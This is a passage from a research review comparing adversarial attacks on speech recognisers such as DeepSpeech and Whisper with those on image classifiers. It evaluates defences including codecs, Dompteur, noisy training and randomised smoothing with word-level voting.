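Prescott and colleagues then ran an adaptive attack that calculated gradients as if the codec changed nothing. They raised the noise limit fivefold, but Whisper's error rate with the neural codecs was only about 7%. An attacker with more knowledge and a higher noise limit should not do less damage, so this result suggested that the attack had failed to find effective noise rather than that the defence was strong.

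A better attack weighted the codebook entries during the search, as AudioHijack does with sound tokens. It caused much higher error rates than the other two attacks at most settings with few or a moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had seemed best against the uninformed attacker, but most of that advantage disappeared. The researchers didn't tune their attack to each codec, so the true protection may be even lower. They also tested no targeted attacks, so their results don't show whether a codec would stop an attacker from choosing the sentence the model transcribes.

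### Making inaudible noise useless

*Dompteur* is based on the idea that a recogniser should ignore what people can't hear. It removes sounds below the masking threshold and frequencies that matter little for speech, then trains the recogniser on the filtered audio.

In the earlier masking example, the filter would delete the attacker's inaudible 50 dB tone at 1,200 hertz. A tone loud enough to pass the filter would also be audible.

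*Dompteur* tries to prevent only inaudible adversarial examples. In tests on Kaldi with an attacker who knew about the filter, listeners could clearly hear the resulting noise. This is a modest but sensible aim, because a victim who hears the noise has a chance to react. The defence gives less protection when nobody is in the room or when the noise resembles a bad connection. It also doesn't address attacks that people hear but find natural, such as a changed intonation or a slight echo.

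### Training on altered recordings

Adversarial training adds adversarial examples to the training data with the correct text. It is among the few defences for image classifiers that have withstood strong attacks, but it requires much more computation than ordinary training when applied to speech. Each attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, which is about as much work as an ordinary training step, so attacking every recording for 50 steps makes training take roughly 50 times as long. One early attempt on speech used a single-step attack to save time, but Olivier and Raj consider this far less robust. A recogniser trained against one kind of attack can remain vulnerable to others.

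Training with ordinary noise takes much less computation, and many developers already do it to make recognisers work in noisy places. Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, tested whether it also helps against attacks. They trained four kinds of recogniser on 100 hours of LibriSpeech, once with the original recordings and once with background noise, echoes and slight speed changes added. They then ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on 300 recordings for each version. The trained network is itself the defence, so an attacker who calculates gradients through it automatically takes the defence into account.

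| Recogniser | Exact success of the attack, plain → noisy training | Distortion | WER on clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder with 5,000 word pieces | 88% → 74% | −27 → −24 dB | 8.2% → 8.6% |
| Encoder-decoder with 1,000 word pieces | 98% → 96% | −42 → −38 dB | 9.2% → 10.0% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 100% → 100% | −35 → −35 dB | 3.1% → 3.0% |
| Transformer | 100% → 100% | −56 → −55 dB | 9.9% → 8.5% |

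Noisy training made one recogniser clearly more robust to attack and another slightly more so, but it made almost no difference to the other two, so Pizzi and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that it improves robustness "across the board". The wav2vec 2.0 model was pretrained on varied audio, which may explain why noisy training did not help it. Oddly, training that model with changes in speed alone forced the attacker to use noise almost twice as loud. Noisy training is still worth doing because it takes little effort and reduced errors on noisy speech for every recogniser, but it is not a reliable way to stop an attack.

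### Adding random noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing adds strong random noise to the input before the model processes it. If the noise is much stronger than the adversarial perturbation, clean and altered recordings become almost indistinguishable, so the model should treat them alike.

For a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, this gives a mathematical guarantee. The classifier labels many noisy copies of the same input, and the most common label wins. Let σ be the typical strength of the random noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. No perturbation smaller than R can change the winner, where

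R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The certified radius, R, limits the perturbation's total size, which is the square root of the sum of its squared samples. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. A more decisive vote or stronger random noise gives a larger radius, but stronger noise also makes the vote less decisive.

Voting fails for speech because noisy copies of a recording rarely produce the same transcription. If a sentence has 15 words and the recogniser gets each one right in 80% of noisy copies, independently of the others, only 3.5% of the copies are transcribed completely correctly, and the rest contain many different mistakes. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcriptions.

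Their solution is to vote on words instead of sentences. They use ROVER, a program from 1997 for combining the output of several recognisers, and feed it transcriptions from a single recogniser. ROVER lines up the words using their timing and takes the most common word at each position:

| Noisy copy | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | close | the | front | door |
| 2 | close | a | front | door |
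| 3 | close | the | frond | door |
| **Result** | **close** | **the** | **front** | **door** |

All three transcriptions differ, so a vote on whole sentences would be a tie, but a vote on each word has a clear winner. With 16 copies of the 15-word sentence, the correct word would have a majority at any one position more than 99% of the time, and the whole sentence would be right about 90% of the time. Real recognisers do less well because they tend to get the same difficult words wrong in many copies.

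Olivier and Raj tested this on Deep Speech 2. These are the error rates on clean speech with the stronger of two noise settings, at which the random noise is only 7 to 11 dB weaker than the speech:

| Version | WER |
|---|---|
| No added noise | 9.7% |
| Added noise, one copy | 63% |
| Added noise, vote on whole sentences with 100 copies | 69% |
| Added noise, vote on words with 16 copies | 50% |
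| Added noise, recogniser trained with such noise, vote on words with 16 copies | 12% |

Most of the improvement comes from training the recogniser to cope with the noise. The vote adds a smaller but useful gain, since the trained version has an error rate of 16% without it. With the weaker noise setting, the complete defence had an error rate of 9%, slightly lower than the original recogniser's.

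The adaptive attack averaged its gradients over 16 noisy copies. To produce nearly the whole target sentence, it needed an SNR of 14 dB at the weaker setting and 8 dB at the stronger one, compared with 27 dB for the unprotected recogniser. Going from 27 to 8 dB takes about 80 times the noise energy, which a listener would easily hear. Żelasko and colleagues had also tried random noise on Deep Speech 2 and reported an error rate of over 80% against the attacker's sentence, which suggested that the defence had stopped the attack completely. But they had not adapted the attack to the noise, which probably explains much of the difference.

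Olivier and Raj's defence reduced the errors that attacks caused but did not prevent them. They describe it as robust to all attacks with inaudible noise, which is fair for attacks meant to produce a chosen sentence but not for those meant only to cause errors. They regard noise at an SNR above 20 to 25 dB as hard to notice. With the stronger setting, an attack at 25 dB still caused an error rate of 60%, compared with 100% for the unprotected recogniser. An attack at 35 dB caused an error rate of 34%, compared with 63% for the unprotected recogniser, which was still about two and a half times the defended rate without an attack.

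Olivier and Raj also proved a version of the guarantee for speech, by asking only whether a noisy transcription stays within a certain error rate of some reference sentence. That question has a yes-or-no answer, so the formula applies with probability p for "yes" and 1 − p for "no". But calculating p reliably takes tens of thousands of transcriptions for each recording, so they didn't issue any certificates. A certificate would show only that a small perturbation can't move most transcriptions far from the reference sentence, not that the sentence is correct.

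Even a finished certificate would cover only very small changes to the audio. With the stronger noise setting (σ = 0.02 of full scale) and a "yes" probability of 90%, the certified radius is 0.0256. Over five seconds of speech, that allows a change of about 3 units per sample on a scale that runs to 32,767. For speech with a typical amplitude of 1,500, this corresponds to an SNR of 54 dB. The attack on the unprotected recogniser used 27 dB, or about 500 times as much noise energy. The observed robustness is therefore far greater than the certificate would guarantee, and a stronger attack could reduce it.

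### How the defences compare

| Defence | Model tested | Adaptive attack tried? | Result against the informed attacker | Cost on clean speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal-dependency test | DeepSpeech | Yes | Score fell from about 0.94 to 0.61; a later attack fooled it every time | Some false alarms and an extra transcription |
| Rounding, downsampling, smoothing | DeepSpeech | Yes | Attacks succeeded 90–100% of the time | From almost none to nearly four times the errors |
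| *WaveGuard* with mel inversion | DeepSpeech | Yes | 95.5% accuracy at −29 dB, no better than guessing at −15 dB | Some false alarms and an extra transcription |
| MP3 compression | Deep Speech 2 | Yes | Attacker needed an SNR of 16 dB instead of 27 dB | WER from 8% to 9% |
| Vocoder with noisy training | Deep Speech 2 | Yes | True text lost, but chosen sentence not produced | WER from 10.9% to about 17% |
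| Vocoder with noisy training | Transformer | No | Unknown | WER from 4.4% to 5.2% |
| Neural codecs | Whisper, wav2vec 2.0 | Yes, for errors only | Much of the gain lost at many settings | Depends on the number of codebooks |
| Noisy training | Four recognisers | Yes | Clear gain on one, slight gain on another | Between 1.4 points better and 0.8 points worse |
| Random noise, noisy training and a vote on words | Deep Speech 2 | Yes | Attacker needed an SNR of 8 dB instead of 27 dB | WER from 9.7% to 12% |

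## Are speech recognisers harder to attack or defend than image classifiers?

Speech recognisers are not clearly harder to attack than image classifiers if the attacker has the whole model. Making a recogniser output a chosen sentence takes more computation than making a classifier pick a wrong label, but it has worked every time on several recognisers. Without the model, speech recognisers are harder to attack, because chosen sentences rarely carry over between separately trained recognisers. Image classifiers have better defences. The best of them still label about three quarters of small test photos correctly under a standard set of attacks, and there is no comparable figure for the speech defences tested so far. Some features of speech make it harder to defend, but researchers have also put much less work into defending it.

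### What researchers believed in 2017

Speech recognition looked harder to attack than two image tasks when Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, tried one method of attack on networks for all three. The image tasks were locating people's joints in photos (pose estimation) and labelling every pixel of a street scene (segmentation).

The method replaces the loss. An attacker who wants to raise the word error rate can't follow its slope, because the rate is a count and doesn't respond to tiny changes in the sound. The CTC loss does respond, but nobody had proved that raising it reliably raises the error rate. Houdini's loss contains the error rate itself:

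loss = P(γ > score of the correct text − score of a rival text) · WER of the rival text

Here γ is a random number drawn from the standard normal distribution. Cisse and colleagues used "forty two" as the rival text for every recording. Against a correct text of ten other words, its word error rate is 100%. If the correct text leads by 2 points, the probability that γ exceeds this lead is 2.3%, so the loss is 0.023. If the two texts are level, the loss is 0.5, and if "forty two" leads by 2 points, it is 0.977. The loss rises towards the true error rate as the rival text's lead grows. Its gradient always points towards a higher score for the rival text and a lower one for the correct text. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct text with the chosen sentence and lowers the loss.

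The untargeted attack worked well on a recogniser modelled on Deep Speech 2. With the smallest perturbation tested, it produced a word error rate 2.3 times as high as an attack using the CTC loss did. Listeners told the altered recordings from the originals 53.7% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The targeted attack mostly failed. In one example, the speaker said "no thanks I am glad to give you such easy happiness" and the target was the fairly similar-sounding "notty am right to leave you soggy happiness", but the recogniser output "no to ex i am right like aluse o yve have misser". When the target sounded very different from the original, the output was wrong but often nothing like the target.

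Cisse and colleagues concluded that targeted attacks seemed "much more challenging" on speech than on visual systems "such as pose estimators or semantic segmentation systems". Carlini and Wagner quoted this sentence a year later without its last words, which makes the comparison appear to cover vision in general, although the original did not include image classifiers.

Carlini and Wagner then reached all 1,000 randomly chosen targets on DeepSpeech, using the plain CTC loss. Their result disproved the belief that the target has to sound like the original. It also suggests that the missing proof for the CTC loss matters little in practice. But it doesn't show that speech is as easy to attack as images. The two teams attacked different recognisers, and Carlini and Wagner let the noise be as loud as necessary and allowed up to 5,000 steps.

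### Features, memory and sentences

Abdullah and colleagues name three differences in design that should affect an attacker, and each of them works in both directions.

Image classifiers almost always take raw pixels, while most speech recognisers of the time first reduced the sound to features that engineers had designed by hand. An attacker has to calculate gradients through this extra step, but since Carlini and Wagner showed how, that has mainly meant more programming. The step also creates a weakness that raw pixels don't have, because an attacker can mangle a command while keeping its features nearly the same. Abdullah and colleagues knew of no such attack outside speech. On balance, hand-designed features probably help the attacker. Newer recognisers that take raw samples, such as wav2vec 2.0, have neither the extra step nor the weakness it creates.

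A network's memory across time makes its gradients less reliable. To find how the first slice of a recording affects the last letter, the attacker multiplies together one slope for every slice in between, and five seconds of sound has 250 slices. If each slope is 0.9, the product is about 4 · 10⁻¹², too small to guide a search. If each is 1.1, the product is about 2 · 10¹⁰, and a single step can overshoot. LSTM cells reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, which may partly explain why the attack sometimes failed on two LSTM models in Olivier and Raj's tests, though DeepSpeech's LSTM layer didn't protect it. A network that uses context also gives the attacker more places to add noise, because noise in one part of the recording can change words in another.

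Speech recognisers differ from image classifiers most in their output. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos, picks one of 1,000 labels, the equivalent of about 10 yes-or-no choices. A recogniser that spells out a 40-character sentence from 26 letters, a space and an apostrophe makes the equivalent of about 190. The beam search that produces the final text also has no gradient, so the attacker has to use a smooth substitute and may miss the exact sentence.

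The size of the output can't fully explain why speech recognisers are hard to attack. A segmentation network labels every pixel, yet Cisse and colleagues still made one output the outline of a cartoon character for a street scene. The greater obstacle may be that a letter can shift along the recording and depends on the letters around it, whereas each pixel has a fixed place in the picture.

If the attacker only wants errors, long outputs make the job easier, because a sentence can go wrong in many places. The recogniser that Qin and colleagues attacked made at least one mistake in 41% of the unaltered recordings. Under the rule used for image classifiers, where any wrong answer counts as a success, all of those recordings would count as successful attacks, so researchers count wrong words instead.

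### One step or thousands

Carlini and Wagner ran one experiment that compares the two fields more directly. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for images in 2014, changes every pixel once, by the same small amount ε:

x′ = x − ε · sign(slope of the loss)

The sign is +1 or −1 for each pixel, depending on whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. This single step is often enough to fool an image classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues took that as evidence that adversarial examples arise because neural networks behave almost like linear functions over short distances, so thousands of tiny effects add up.

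On arithmetic alone, audio seems easier to attack than images because a recording contains more numbers to change. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers. If changing each number slightly moves a score by 0.0003, changing all of them moves it by 0.92. Five seconds of audio has 80,000 samples, so the same effect per sample would move the score by 24. If networks were fully linear, a single-step attack should change a transcription very easily.

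A single-step attack did not make DeepSpeech output the chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner plotted the CTC loss along two straight lines from the same recording, one in the direction of the single step and the other towards an adversarial example they had already found by a long search. The loss at first fell faster in the single-step direction but soon levelled off. Along the other line, it eventually fell below 10, where DeepSpeech output the chosen sentence.

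A loss with two samples shows how this can happen. Let a and b be the changes to the samples, and let the loss be (a − 1)² + (b − 5)². The loss starts at 26, and both slopes are negative, so the attacker raises both samples. Raising both by 1 gives a loss of 16, by 2 a loss of 10, by 3 a loss of 8 and by 4 a loss of 10, so whole steps in this direction never get below 8. An attacker who recalculates the slopes after every step stops raising a at 1, keeps raising b, and reaches zero after five steps. If the loss were linear, the slopes would never change, and the first direction would keep lowering the loss however far the attacker went.

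The experiment shows that a linear approximation around the original recording is not enough to find audio that DeepSpeech transcribes as a chosen sentence. It doesn't refute the linear explanation in general, because the loss fell at first, as that explanation predicts. Carlini and Wagner could also use the single step to cause transcription errors, though a longer search did so with less noise.

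The comparison is also slightly unfair. On images, the method usually has to produce only a wrong label, and the closest equivalent in speech is a wrong transcription, which one step can achieve. The failure may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of producing one exact sentence as to any difference between sound and images. Carlini and Wagner attribute it to the MFCC calculation and the LSTM layer, but they call their evidence preliminary and didn't test a recogniser without those components.

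### Is a change of 8/255 as small as −31 dB?

Researchers who test image classifiers often let the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or 3.1% of the range. Carlini and Wagner's average distortion of −31 dB is 2.8% of the recording's peak. These percentages measure different things, because the first is a limit relative to the full range of possible values and the second is an average relative to the recording's own peak.

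The image limit is relative to the full range from black to white, whatever the picture contains, while the audio figure is relative to the peak of one recording. If that peak is 10,000, the largest change to any sample is 282. That is 1.4% of the recording's own range, from −10,000 to 10,000, and only 0.4% of the range the file format allows. By the rule for images, the audio perturbation would count as several times smaller.

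The image limit also binds every attack, while −31 dB is only an average, and some of Carlini and Wagner's examples were far louder.

Even a fair conversion wouldn't show which changes people notice. According to Abdullah and colleagues, a sound needs about eight times the intensity to seem twice as loud. At −31 dB, the perturbation has about 1/1,260 of the intensity of the loudest speech, so by this rule it seems roughly a tenth as loud. Whether anyone notices it depends on how well the speech masks it, while the visibility of a change to a photo depends on things like whether it falls on clear sky or gravel. Abdullah and colleagues consider the usual image measures inadequate for sound, because a jarring noise can be small by those measures. They also criticise listening tests for ignoring the listeners' age, first language and equipment.

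### The work behind one example

Input size doesn't separate the two fields clearly, since a recording lies between the two common kinds of test image:

| | CIFAR-10 photo | ImageNet photo, 224 × 224 pixels | Five seconds of speech, DeepSpeech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers the attacker can change | 3,072 | 150,528 | 80,000 |
| Possible values of each number | 256 | 256 | 65,536 |
| Possible outputs | 10 labels | 1,000 labels | Any text of up to 250 characters |

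The number of steps differs much more. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, gives 100 steps as the default for a standard attack, while the attack on DeepSpeech used up to 5,000. But in later tests the DeepSpeech attack usually succeeded within about 100 steps, so both may need a similar number for a first success.

Each step is slow, however. Carlini and Wagner's attack took an hour for 5,000 steps, or about 0.7 seconds per step on their graphics card, partly because the recurrent layer has to process the slices in order. That is manageable for an attacker with one recording, but harder for someone who wants to test or train a defence with thousands. Even image researchers limit their tests to save computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* tested only a quarter of the CIFAR photos and cut the attack to 40 steps, which made its models look about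 half a percentage point more accurate.

### What image classifiers can withstand

Image researchers share a public leaderboard, RobustBench, which runs the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack, on every model and reports the percentage of images the model still labels correctly. On CIFAR-10, when each colour value can change by up to 8/255, a classifier with ordinary training gets 0%. A well-known 2018 network trained on adversarial examples gets 44%, and the best model in late 2020 got 66%.

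In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed the leaderboard's 186 models, none of which was newer than 2024. The most robust CIFAR-10 model labelled 75.3% of photos correctly under attack and 93.6% without one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* puts a different model of the same design in first place, so the exact lead is uncertain.

These are the averages for each test. The last column shows how much accuracy on unaltered images the robust models lose compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design:

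| Images and limit on the attack | Models | Correct, no attack | Correct under attack | Accuracy lost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 per value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

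Robustness to small perturbations is therefore far from solved for images too, especially when there are many classes. The figures also cover only one kind of change at a time. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey by an independent researcher, cites a study that tested 16 image models against nine kinds of attack. When the attacker could pick the most damaging kind, the models did worse than random guessing.

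The image leaderboard RobustBench fixes the size of the perturbation and counts the errors, while many speech papers fix the attacker's goal and measure how loud the noise has to be. For example, Olivier and Raj's defence forced the attacker to use about 80 times as much noise energy to produce a chosen sentence. That is a substantial gain, but it cannot be converted into a percentage on RobustBench.

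This defence would not qualify for the RobustBench leaderboard. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper that introduced it, excludes models that use randomness, models whose gradients are zero, and models that run a search while classifying. Such defences often only make it harder to compute an attack, so tests with a fixed set of attacks can overestimate their robustness. The first rule excludes defences that add random noise, and the second would affect those that round samples or replace them with codebook entries. The closest comparison with the image figures would come from a recogniser trained on strong adversarial examples, the kind of defence whose computing demands speech researchers have found hardest to meet.

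### Proofs instead of tests

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. A better attack can't lower it, but it covers only the kind and size of perturbation in the proof. RobustBench doesn't rank models by certified accuracy and refers readers elsewhere for it.

Taking a vote among noisy copies of an input works well for image classifiers because they choose from a fixed list of labels. For speech, Olivier and Raj's guarantee would cover an average change of only about 0.009% of full scale per sample, even with their stronger noise setting and 90% agreement among the copies. The CIFAR-10 test with a total change of 0.5 allows an average of 0.9% of the range per colour value, about 100 times as much. The CIFAR-10 figure is the size of a test attack rather than a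 proven guarantee, but it gives an idea of how little the speech guarantee would cover.

Proofs need checking too. According to Talluri, a benchmark called SoundnessBench revealed bugs in three established programs that verify neural networks.

### Harder to defend, or less studied?

The first reason to think speech recognisers are harder to defend is that their output is longer. Suppose a recogniser under attack got 75% of words right, the same as the share of photos classified correctly in the best CIFAR-10 result. If the errors were independent, it would get a ten-word sentence completely right only 6% of the time. To be useful, a recogniser therefore has to be much more robust on each word than a classifier is on each photo.

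Abdullah and colleagues add two arguments against adversarial training for speech, but tested neither. The first is that it would make recognisers less accurate on ordinary speech, which vendors could not accept. This is a fair concern, but robust image classifiers also lose accuracy on ordinary images. The second argument is stronger. When an attacker mangles a command so that its features stay the same, the network receives nearly the same numbers for the mangled command and the normal one. Neither more training nor a larger network can therefore make it reject one and accept the other. The defender would have to change the features, which took engineers decades to develop.

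There is also good evidence that speech has had less attention than images. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner knew of no defence that anyone had tested outside images. By late 2020, RobustBench counted more than 2,000 papers on adversarial robustness. Abdullah and colleagues listed five defences for voice systems that year, and four tried to tell a loudspeaker from a living person. The fifth dealt with perturbations like those of Carlini and Wagner, and Tramèr and colleagues soon broke it. Talluri's testing toolkit, released in 2026, has more than 37 attacks that alter a model's input, plus two for audio. Talluri points out that better attacks have defeated diffusion-based purification on images, and that nobody has tested it as thoroughly on audio.

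A shared benchmark probably matters as much as the number of papers. When more than 50 image defences were retested with AutoAttack, all but one had lower accuracy than their original papers had claimed, often by more than 10 percentage points. Four of the defended models on the 2020 leaderboard scored below 2%. Researchers could then discard the weak defences and build on the ones that survived. Speech defences, from WaveGuard to neural codecs, were each tested with their own choice of recognisers, recordings and attacks, so a weak one can look good for longer.

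The neglect was partly deliberate. In 2020, Abdullah and colleagues advised researchers to concentrate on attacks that need no access to the model, because vendors kept their recognisers secret and adversarial examples rarely transferred between models. That advice made sense for Siri and Alexa, but it is weaker now that many products are built on public models, whose weights an attacker can download.

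If an attack has to come through a loudspeaker, a device can check whether the sound comes from a person, a defence with no obvious equivalent for image files. Abdullah and colleagues describe a detector that does this from up to five metres away and remains effective against an informed attacker, but it offers no protection against an altered file submitted directly.

Difficulty and lack of attention are hard to separate as explanations because the first partly causes the second. Long outputs and slow networks make each experiment take a lot of computation, so fewer people run them. Lack of attention better explains why there are no comparable figures, since nothing about speech prevents researchers from agreeing on a few public recognisers, fixed noise limits and a common set of attacks. Difficulty better explains the weak certificates and the commands that exploit the features, and a benchmark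 alone would fix neither. The most informative experiment would be to train a recogniser on strong, multi-step adversarial examples and test it under such shared rules. If it still failed badly after training with as much computing power as image researchers use, the case for difficulty would be much stronger.
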